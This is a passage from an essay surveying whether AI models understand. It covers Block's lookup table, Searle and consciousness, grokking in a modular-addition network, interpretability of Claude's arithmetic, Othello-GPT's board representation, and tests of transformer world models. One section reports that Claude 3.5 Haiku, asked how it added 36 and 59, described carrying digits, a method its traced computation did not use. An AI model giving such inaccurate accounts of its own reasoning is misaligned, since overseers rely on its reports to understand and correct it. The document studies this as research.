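Making meaning depend on history also creates a difficulty. If someone set a network's weights at random and happened to produce an exact copy of a trained model, the copy would give the same answers through the same computations. But on a history-based theory, none of its states would represent anything, because none had ever helped it succeed. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to look for a theory of meaning based on what a system's states do now.

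### Block's table and the behavioural view

Another response to all three arguments is that understanding consists of certain abilities and requires nothing beyond them. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and proposed asking instead whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. To those who said that a machine might write a sonnet without meaning it, he replied that we could ask it why it wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". If it answered that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and kept giving answers this good, he doubted that anyone would dismiss it as a simple trick.

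Dennett developed this into a theory of mind. We predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, which works far better than tracing its circuits. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour this way. He also thought that understanding consists of having enough of the right abilities, and that there is no extra ingredient for Searle's man to look for.

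In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine as an objection to the purely behavioural version of this view. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and returns the next line. The machine would pass Turing's test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

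No one could build the table. Even in a five-minute conversation, the judge might type 500 characters. English carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2⁵⁰⁰ (around 10¹⁵⁰) sensible things the judge could type, and the table needs a reply to each. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett concluded from such numbers that anything that actually passed a demanding conversational test would have to produce its answers in some cleverer way than looking them up.

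Both men can be right. Block's machine shows that understanding isn't the same as giving good answers, even if the machine could never be built. If they were the same, the table would understand, however large it had to be. But because no such table can exist, good answers to questions nobody anticipated are still evidence of something better than a table.

Block's conclusion is much weaker than Searle's. Block thought intelligence depends on how a system processes information, so a program of the right kind might have it. We have a similar reason for preferring EQUATION to LOOK-UP in the example of falling objects.

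Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5, when told to play a particular character, was judged human in 73% of five-minute conversations, more often than the real people it competed with. The result matters a good deal to someone who agrees with Turing, but it doesn't affect Searle's argument, which already assumes that the answers are perfect.

### Does understanding require consciousness?

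Searle's 1980 article is about *intentionality*, the property thoughts have of being about something, and not directly about consciousness, but he later linked the two. He observed that we always think of a thing in a particular way. Someone who has never heard of chemical formulas can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, though anyone who wants either will reach for the same glass. Searle held that no outside description of a person's behaviour or brain could settle which one the person wants, but that conscious experience does. He concluded that a state can be about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious. On this view, a sleeping translator still understands French because she can wake up and think about it.

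The step about outside descriptions needs the most support. If we ask two people whether the glass contains hydrogen, the one who has learned some chemistry will answer differently. Searle could say that their answers need interpreting too, but it isn't clear how consciousness would determine which interpretation is right.

Others appeal to the ordinary meaning of "understand." Mind Matters (2023) quotes the philosopher Philip Goff, who says that in one everyday sense to understand is "to consciously grasp some truth about reality." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, suspect that much of this dispute is about definitions. They imagine a chatbot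 called Z that excels on every possible benchmark but seems to have no experiences, and find that schools of AI research disagree about whether Z understands.

Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. He uses Block's distinction between *phenomenal* consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and *access* consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley says that where understanding does need consciousness, it needs only access consciousness, and that current AI models can reproduce the relevant aspects of it. He doesn't claim that these models have experiences.

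Experiments on people give some support to the first part of this. In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to say whether a number was larger or smaller than 5, and flashed another number just beforehand, too briefly for them to see. People responded faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5, so their brains had evidently processed the hidden number's size without their being aware of it. However, judging size is a very small part of understanding numbers, and the result doesn't show that anyone could follow a proof unconsciously.

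In *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, Masley also questions the assumption that we know our own inner experience with certainty. This matters for the Chinese room because the main reason to think that nothing there understands Chinese is the man's report that he doesn't. He is surely right that he can't say what the symbols mean. But if people can process meanings without being aware of it, his report is less reliable evidence about what else is going on in him.

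### What experiments could settle

No experiment on a language model could refute Searle, because he allows for perfect answers and his argument applies to every program, whatever researchers find inside it. Experiments can show whether a particular model works like Block's lookup table, but they can't test his claim about what counts as intelligence. Whether understanding requires consciousness depends partly on what we mean by "understanding", and nobody has an accepted test for experience in a machine. Psychologists can still find out how much people understand without awareness.

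The arguments about grounding are more open to evidence. The bear attack example led to a prediction about language models that turned out to be wrong. Researchers can also look for internal states that track facts about the world, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They can compare a model before and after further training to see whether training for true answers strengthens those states. Such results could show that a model meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, but not that meeting them is enough for meaning.

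Masley observes that people who say AI can't really think often infer that it will never discover anything new. Searle's argument doesn't support that inference, because the man in the room answers every question as well as a native speaker. Someone could accept the argument completely and still expect a computer to make discoveries.

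## The case that understanding comes in several kinds

Hinton, Pearl and Searle each look for one thing a system must have to understand, whether that is a rich set of features, a causal model or something like the biology of a brain. Other researchers think there is no single requirement, and that a system may understand in one way but not another.

In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% said that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% said it could not. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report this split in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* and suggest that AI has produced new modes of understanding, "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts". Human understanding needs little data and ends in a small model with clear causes. For example, Ptolemy described the planets with circles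 upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Language models rely instead on an enormous number of correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer expect language models to do best on problems where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is scarce but the causal mechanisms are strong.

They also caution that a good test score can come from a trick. The language model BERT came close to human scores on a test of choosing which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" often gave the answer away. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing. We therefore need some way to tell a new kind of understanding from a large collection of tricks.

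### Concepts and facts

Beckmann and Queloz try to explain machine understanding by looking inside the models. They start from the familiar idea that understanding means seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what is connected.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways one thing can appear. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a single direction in a model's activation space that responds to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it.

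*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts the way they are connected in reality. If the vector at the word "Bridge" already points strongly in the Golden Gate Bridge direction, the operations that transform each position separately can add the directions for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". The weights used in these operations therefore act as stored facts. Several such connections may contribute to one answer. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Stored facts stay the same after training, but a model can also track something that changes, as a small network called Othello-GPT does with the state of a game board.

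*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a general rule. Someone who has it no longer needs to remember the individual cases and can handle new ones. The best evidence for this tier comes from a very small network.

### A network that stopped memorising

A researcher once left a training run going while on holiday and returned to find that the network, which had only memorised its examples before the holiday, now answered new ones correctly. This delayed change is called *grokking*, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel.

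In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock that starts again at 113 instead of 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The network was trained on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

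The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had never seen, much as LOOK-UP would. Its accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes.

### Adding on a circle

We can picture what the network had learned by spacing the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 evenly around a circle, where *p* is the number at which counting starts again. Each number is then an angle, and we can add two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other. If *p* is 7, the number 3 is three sevenths of a full turn and 6 is six sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, which ends at the same place as two sevenths, so 3 + 6 = 2.

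The network represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle before they return to the start. The network then adds the angles *x* and *y* of its two numbers using identities taught in school:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

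Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score, by turning back through the angle for *c* and measuring how close that comes to the starting point:

score = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and this happens only for the right answer. The table shows the scores for 3 + 6 with *p* = 7.

| Possible answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
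|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores highest at each frequency, but two wrong answers score 0.62. Those two are different at each frequency, so when the scores are added, the right answer, 2, has by far the highest total. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would be much less reliable, because at *k* = 1 the answers on either side of the right one score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five were weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and each of its neighbours about −2.

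Nobody had built this method into the network, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that the network used it. They found that a sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the actual scores with this sum made the error on unseen sums even smaller. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

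They made similar removals at different stages of training and found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised the training sums. The circle method then developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Training also included *weight decay*, which constantly pushed the weights to be smaller and eventually cleared away the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only during this last phase. Without any such pressure, the networks didn't grok.

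*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the circle method needs weights of the same size for any number of examples, so with enough examples weight decay favours the circle method. This implies that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on only a small number of examples, because memorising them takes smaller weights than the circle method. Vikrant Varma and colleagues confirmed this in 2023 and called the reversal "ungrokking".

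Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit satisfies the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. This seems generous. The circuit does connect thousands of facts through a true principle and apply it to new cases. But the number 113 is built into its angles, so the network could not compute 55 + 71 if counting started again at 109, which a child who understands clocks could work out. The network would do badly on the what-if questions that Barman and colleagues consider the highest level of their test.

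Having learned a principle is also different from being able to find a new one. Beckmann and Queloz call the first *crystallised* understanding and the second *fluid*, after a distinction psychologists make about intelligence. The addition circuit is crystallised because it stays fixed once training ends. Chollet's grid puzzles test for fluid understanding, since each puzzle has its own rule. Beckmann and Queloz observed that language models typically had more difficulty with them than people do, although some reasoning models, such as o3, have done well on them.

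### Understanding as compression

Grokking replaces a long list with a short rule, and some philosophers think all understanding consists of this. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof to write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the main idea and the rules of the system, and works out the rest when needed. Wilkenfeld says that one person understands something better than another if they can produce more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation.

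A common measure of this is *minimum description length*, which adds the length of a rule to the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. One answer modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits to store, so a list of answers to the roughly 3,800 training sums takes about 26,000 bits. The rule "add, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" takes one line, leaves nothing unexplained and also covers the other 9,000 sums.

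Wilkenfeld would rather not divide understanding into kinds, and wants one account that covers proofs, people and paintings. Mitchell and Krakauer call for different modes of understanding, but *Understanding Understanding* (2024) also proposes a single framework, in which only the questions, answers and explanations vary. Wei places understanding on one scale, from minimal through everyday and scientific to ideal.

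These accounts disagree with Beckmann and Queloz less than they seem to, because all three tiers involve compression. A feature stands in for many descriptions of a bridge, as a rule stands in for many sums. But a single scale for whole systems would hide many of the differences between them. The addition network has learned a principle that many people never learn, but it has learned nothing else. It isn't clear how it should rank against a model that has learned thousands of facts about bridges but no theory of them.

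Not every compression amounts to understanding. Wilkenfeld points out that a computer could shorten a proof by finding repeated strings of symbols, which would help nobody understand it. He therefore counts only compression that people can use to reconstruct what they need. This test works for people but is awkward to apply to machines. A better requirement for machines might be that the short version also gives right answers about cases outside the original list, as the circle method does, unlike a compressed file.

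Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, apply a similar standard to intelligence. They distinguish having many capabilities from using them ever more efficiently and quickly, and reserve the word "intelligence" for the latter. By this measure, a large model that has hundreds of separate tricks for arithmetic is less impressive than its scores suggest.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

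In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, does arithmetic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's computation using features that people can interpret. They then traced which features influenced which others on a particular question, and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

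To add 36 and 59, the model uses two main paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Combining the paths this way gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

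When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced this conversation too and found the same two paths as before, with no carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the addition itself without that help.

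The schoolbook explanation is a correct account of why the sum is 95, even though the model didn't calculate it that way. On Hills's account, giving such an explanation in one's own words is part of understanding why something is true. The model therefore seems to have separate abilities to explain addition and to add, which aren't connected here. For people who think that understanding comes in several kinds, this is a good example of a machine separating two kinds that usually occur together in a person.

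Although the fact about 6 and 9 is memorised, the model uses it far more widely than a student could use a memorised sum such as 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add 38 or 39 minutes to a starting time.

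### Many mechanisms in one model

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model activates features for Texas and uses them to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". But the model also used a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that didn't go through Texas.

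Beckmann and Queloz conclude that principled and shallow mechanisms typically run side by side in the same model. They compare the model's answer to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Often the mechanisms complement each other, as the two paths for addition do, but sometimes the shallow ones prevail. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, yet the models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. Other mechanisms respond to what the sentences are about, and their influence outweighs that of the logical circuit.

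A 2025 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues supports this picture for whole models. They separated weights that matter a little on many inputs from weights that matter a lot on only a few. Removing the second group damaged the models' ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely spared their ability to reason logically and to answer questions using a supplied text.

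People rely on shortcuts too, as Kahneman's work shows. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice and override a shortcut, and that they try to explain more and more with fewer principles. Language models don't consistently do this, so Beckmann and Queloz argue that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a few good principles or many separate tricks. That is true of an ordinary score, though well-chosen questions can narrow the possibilities, as the question about 2.5 seconds did for LOOK-UP. Tracing is not yet a general alternative. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published cases from the successes. So we know that both sorts of mechanism exist in one model, but not how often each determines the answer.

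### Can a view with several kinds be wrong?

If a system fails one test of understanding, someone who believes there are several kinds can always say that it understands in another way, so their view seems impossible to refute.

Mitchell and Krakauer are open to this charge. They suggest that if language models succeed by using correlations on an enormous scale, we could perhaps consider that a new form of understanding. But then any system with good enough scores would have its own form of understanding, including LOOK-UP. Mitchell and Krakauer want scientists to develop ways of revealing how different systems work, but they don't say what findings would show that a system doesn't understand.

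Beckmann and Queloz have a better reply, because each of their tiers makes a claim about a system's insides that could turn out to be false:

- A concept requires a feature that responds to the thing under many descriptions and responds most strongly only to that thing. Changing the feature must change what the model says about it.
- Grasp of a changing situation requires an internal record of that situation which researchers can read. When they alter the record, the model's answers must change to match.
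- A principle requires a procedure inside the network that gives right answers in new cases, and the network must fail without it.

Some systems fail these tests. For its first few thousand passes, the addition network got every training sum right but had no working procedure for other sums. Beckmann and Queloz also say that a common mechanism called an induction head doesn't reach the third tier. If "Michael Jordan" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model complete a later "Michael" with "Jordan". It works for any pair of words, even random ones, but it doesn't unite any facts.

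The second test is the least secure. Someone who knew what to look for could work out the position of the jet stream from the numbers in a climate simulation, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. Requiring that changes to the record change the result doesn't exclude the simulation, because changing its numbers would also change the simulated weather. Beckmann and Queloz therefore emphasize the form of the record, which should be simple enough to read off directly. How simple it looks can depend on how researchers divide up the network. Williams and colleagues think there is no single right division, and would judge one by how well it helps us predict and control what the network does, which is a matter of degree.

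Passing a test also shows only that a mechanism exists and can affect the model's answers. Even if the circuit for logical form passed the third test, the model might still reject a valid argument about apples because another mechanism overrode that circuit.

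## Do transformers learn laws or collections of shortcuts?

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas" partly by identifying the state as Texas and partly by a shortcut. Which kind of mechanism does a transformer come to rely on when it gets a whole subject right? A *heuristic* is a shortcut rule that gives right answers in familiar cases without capturing why they are right.

If Hinton is right that really good prediction takes understanding, transformers should learn laws, and one that predicts the moves of a game almost perfectly should contain something like the rules. Someone who follows Pearl would expect a network trained only on observations to do well on familiar kinds of questions and badly on new ones, unless its data happened to show the effects of interventions. People who stress step-by-step reasoning worry that a small transformer that answers immediately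 may be unable to update the board move by move through a sixty-move game, because it has far fewer than sixty layers. If understanding comes in several kinds, we should find both laws and shortcuts. Searle's argument gives no reason to expect one over the other.

To test these expectations, researchers train small transformers on artificial worlds whose laws they know exactly.

### A network that never saw the board

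Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with four discs in the middle at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) generated 20 million Othello games by picking legal moves at random, then trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. It received each game as a list of up to 60 tokens such as "C5". The lists contained no description of the board, of which squares are next to each other, or of how discs change colour.

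On new games, Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games outside its training data.

They then used *probes*, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity, here whether a square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the activity, was wrong on more than 20% of squares. A slightly more powerful probe was wrong on as few as 1.7%. Most of the information must have come from training, rather than from the probe computing the board from a record of the moves. An untrained network also carries some record of the moves, but the same sort of probe was wrong on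 about 26% of squares when used on one.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probe had done so badly. They trained linear probes to classify each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour, and these probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and a single rule covers both if it is stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". The direction for "mine" represents black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black can't find a consistent direction.

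A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then let the network continue. They counted as an error each legal move on the altered board that the network missed and each illegal move it included. Judged against the altered board, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and the predictions after the edit averaged 0.12. Nanda and colleagues did slightly better with a simpler edit, adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer.

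Li and colleagues also tried boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is the hardest to explain if the network only stores correlations between moves, because no sequence of moves in the training data leads to such a board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy.

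### Many small rules

Othello-GPT has a record of the board and uses it, but it can't compute that record as a programmer would, by applying one rule for turning discs over after each move. Its eight layers are too few to apply the rule move by move through a game of sixty moves.

Researchers who looked at individual neurons in 2024 found much more local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that is active when a player has just taken A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. It pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The player has quite likely just captured discs along that row, but the move may have captured discs in another direction instead, so the neuron is sometimes wrong and other neurons have to correct it. The rule also doesn't cover any other row.

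Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, where the network computes which moves are legal, trees no more than four questions deep predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell to less than 1% of its previous value in 7.7% of the positions with the pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do roughly what the trees suggest. Even in positions with the pattern, though, the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it. Singh and colleagues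 also mention circuits, discovered in 2025, that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and don't fit into lists of local rules.

Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the network uses several methods at once. In the second half of a game, it often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its record of the board becomes correct. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a cruder method may be enough. But editing the network's record of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

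Some researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". The phrase fits the bet about A4, but it fits the neurons that detect legal moves less well. If a network had a neuron for every pattern that makes a move legal, those neurons together would amount to the law, written out square by square. Unlike shortcuts, they would give the right answer in every position. But they would be a less compact method than a general rule. A child who understands how discs are trapped can play on a ten-by-ten board, whereas the network would need new neurons for every new square. Transformers can find more compact methods, as the grokking experiments on addition showed, but nobody has found one in Othello-GPT.

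### The map of Manhattan

A model's accuracy may reveal little about how completely it has learned a set of rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the game.

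Their main experiment used the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They computed the shortest route for each ride and turned it into a list of directions such as "east" and "north". A transformer trained on 2.9 million of these routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. They trained another transformer on 91 million random routes through the same streets.

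If two routes have reached the same corner and have the same destination, the ways to continue are the same for both. The transformer trained on shortest routes allowed the same continuations for both in only about 10% of cases, and the one trained on wandering routes did so in about 50%. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the second transformer's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

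Next they sometimes replaced the turn a transformer chose with a random legal one, forcing a detour. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wanderings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The training data for the transformer in the middle column contained no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The other transformer was trained on many odd routes, and although its map was wrong in places, it was accurate enough for the model to find a detour.

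The result was similar in Othello, where the network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Random moves work somewhat like an experiment, because nobody chose them for reasons that also affect what happens next. Champions rarely play bad moves, so their games rarely show what follows one. This supports the view that passive training can teach some causal knowledge if the data are varied in the right way. It also fits the theorems of Richens and Everitt, which link causal knowledge to coping with change.

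### Orbits without gravity

Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where planets will be, but Newton's law of gravity can also be used to answer many other questions. It gives the force between two bodies as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a transformer that could predict orbits had learned Newton's law.

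They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. This produced about 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where R² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. A planet moves little in a week, so a high score is less impressive than it sounds. But the transformer's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that no planet would move.

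Vafa and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the transformer, training it further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They first did this for our own solar system, supplying 1% of the true forces, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems to predict the size of the force. For each of five different samples of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the simple formula that best fits the transformer's predictions.

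| Sample | Best-fitting formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |

The five formulas have nothing to do with gravity, and three of them don't include the distance. The search method did not cause the errors, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple program that had access to each planet's true state (the masses and the planet's relative position and velocity). They also trained a transformer on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

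They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't use Newton's law. A search for short formulas always returns a formula, and if the network's answers follow no simple law, which formula it returns may depend on which points happen to be in the sample. All five formulas came from the same fine-tuned network. The table shows that this network had no law of gravity ready to use, but it doesn't show that the network had learned five false laws.

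### The inductive bias probe

A network might track the state of a solar system without being good at predicting force, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. It gives a network many new tasks with only a few examples each. Many rules fit those examples, and the probe checks whether the ones the network settles on depend on the true state of the world.

Imagine a network that has learned to predict the movements of a lift in a building with five floors. Each journey begins on floor 1 and consists of the moves "up", "down" and "stay". The lift can't go down from floor 1 or up from floor 5. To find out whether the network tracks the floor, we would proceed as follows:

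1. Give each floor a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a few journeys, each with the label of the floor where it ends.
3. Have the copy label some other journeys.
4. Start again with new random labels and a fresh copy, and repeat this many times.
5. See how often each pair of journeys received the same label.

Journey A is "up, up, down" and journey B is "up". Both end on floor 2. Journey C, "up, up", ends on floor 3. The table shows four rounds for two possible networks.

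| Random labels of floors 2 and 3 | Network that tracks the floor (A, B, C) | Network that tracks only the possible moves (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both networks always give A and B the same label, as they should. The network that tracks the floor gives B and C the same label only in the two rounds out of four when their floors have the same label. The other network has learned only where the lift can go next, which it would predict perfectly. But the lift can go both up and down from floors 2 and 3, so this network can't distinguish B from C and gives them the same label in every round.

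The probe turns these comparisons into two scores:

respecting state = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. On Othello, where the state is the board instead of the floor, their transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the game therefore made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards. It did particularly badly on different boards with the same legal moves, much like the lift network that can't distinguish B from C.

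For the orbits, they used random linear functions of the planets' state instead of the random labels. The transformer's outputs were similar for some orbits in very different states and different for some in nearly the same state.

### Reconciling the two pictures of Othello

Oddly, a network can represent the board almost perfectly yet make very little use of that representation in new tasks. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers an explanation. At any point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes read those squares more accurately than the others, and the difference grows in deeper layers.

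To explain this, Rofin and colleagues retrained the network and measured how much each part of the training signal contributed to its record of each square. The error on the next move strengthened the record of squares that affect that move, but had no detectable effect on the others. The network learned those indirectly, for two reasons. First, a square that doesn't matter now may matter later, and later predictions can draw on what the network computed earlier. Second, the network uses the same weights throughout the game, so the computation it learns for a square when it matters also runs when it doesn't. The network therefore records the whole board, but some squares less firmly than others.

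The low scores also understate how much the transformer had learned. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict whether there were more black or white discs on the board, and it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. Pretraining should not have helped this much if the network had learned only which moves are legal. It seems fairer to say that Othello-GPT has a model of the board, shaped by the task of predicting moves, than that it has none.

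### The reply from Liu and colleagues

The orbit experiment looks worse for transformers, but Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that its design was at fault. Their first objection is that, of the 7,000 bins, those that are neighbours in space, such as 3,500 and 3,501, start training with random vectors no more alike than those of any other two bins. The transformer therefore has to discover from the data which bins are close together.

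Liu and colleagues examined the original transformer and found that it had only partly managed this. The best linear reading of a bin's position from its vector had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network can't reliably compute *r* from a map like that, let alone 1/*r*². (They concede that a better map might be stored in some form that a linear probe would miss.) In a simpler experiment with waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *D*:

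1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

By this formula, someone who doubles the number of bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

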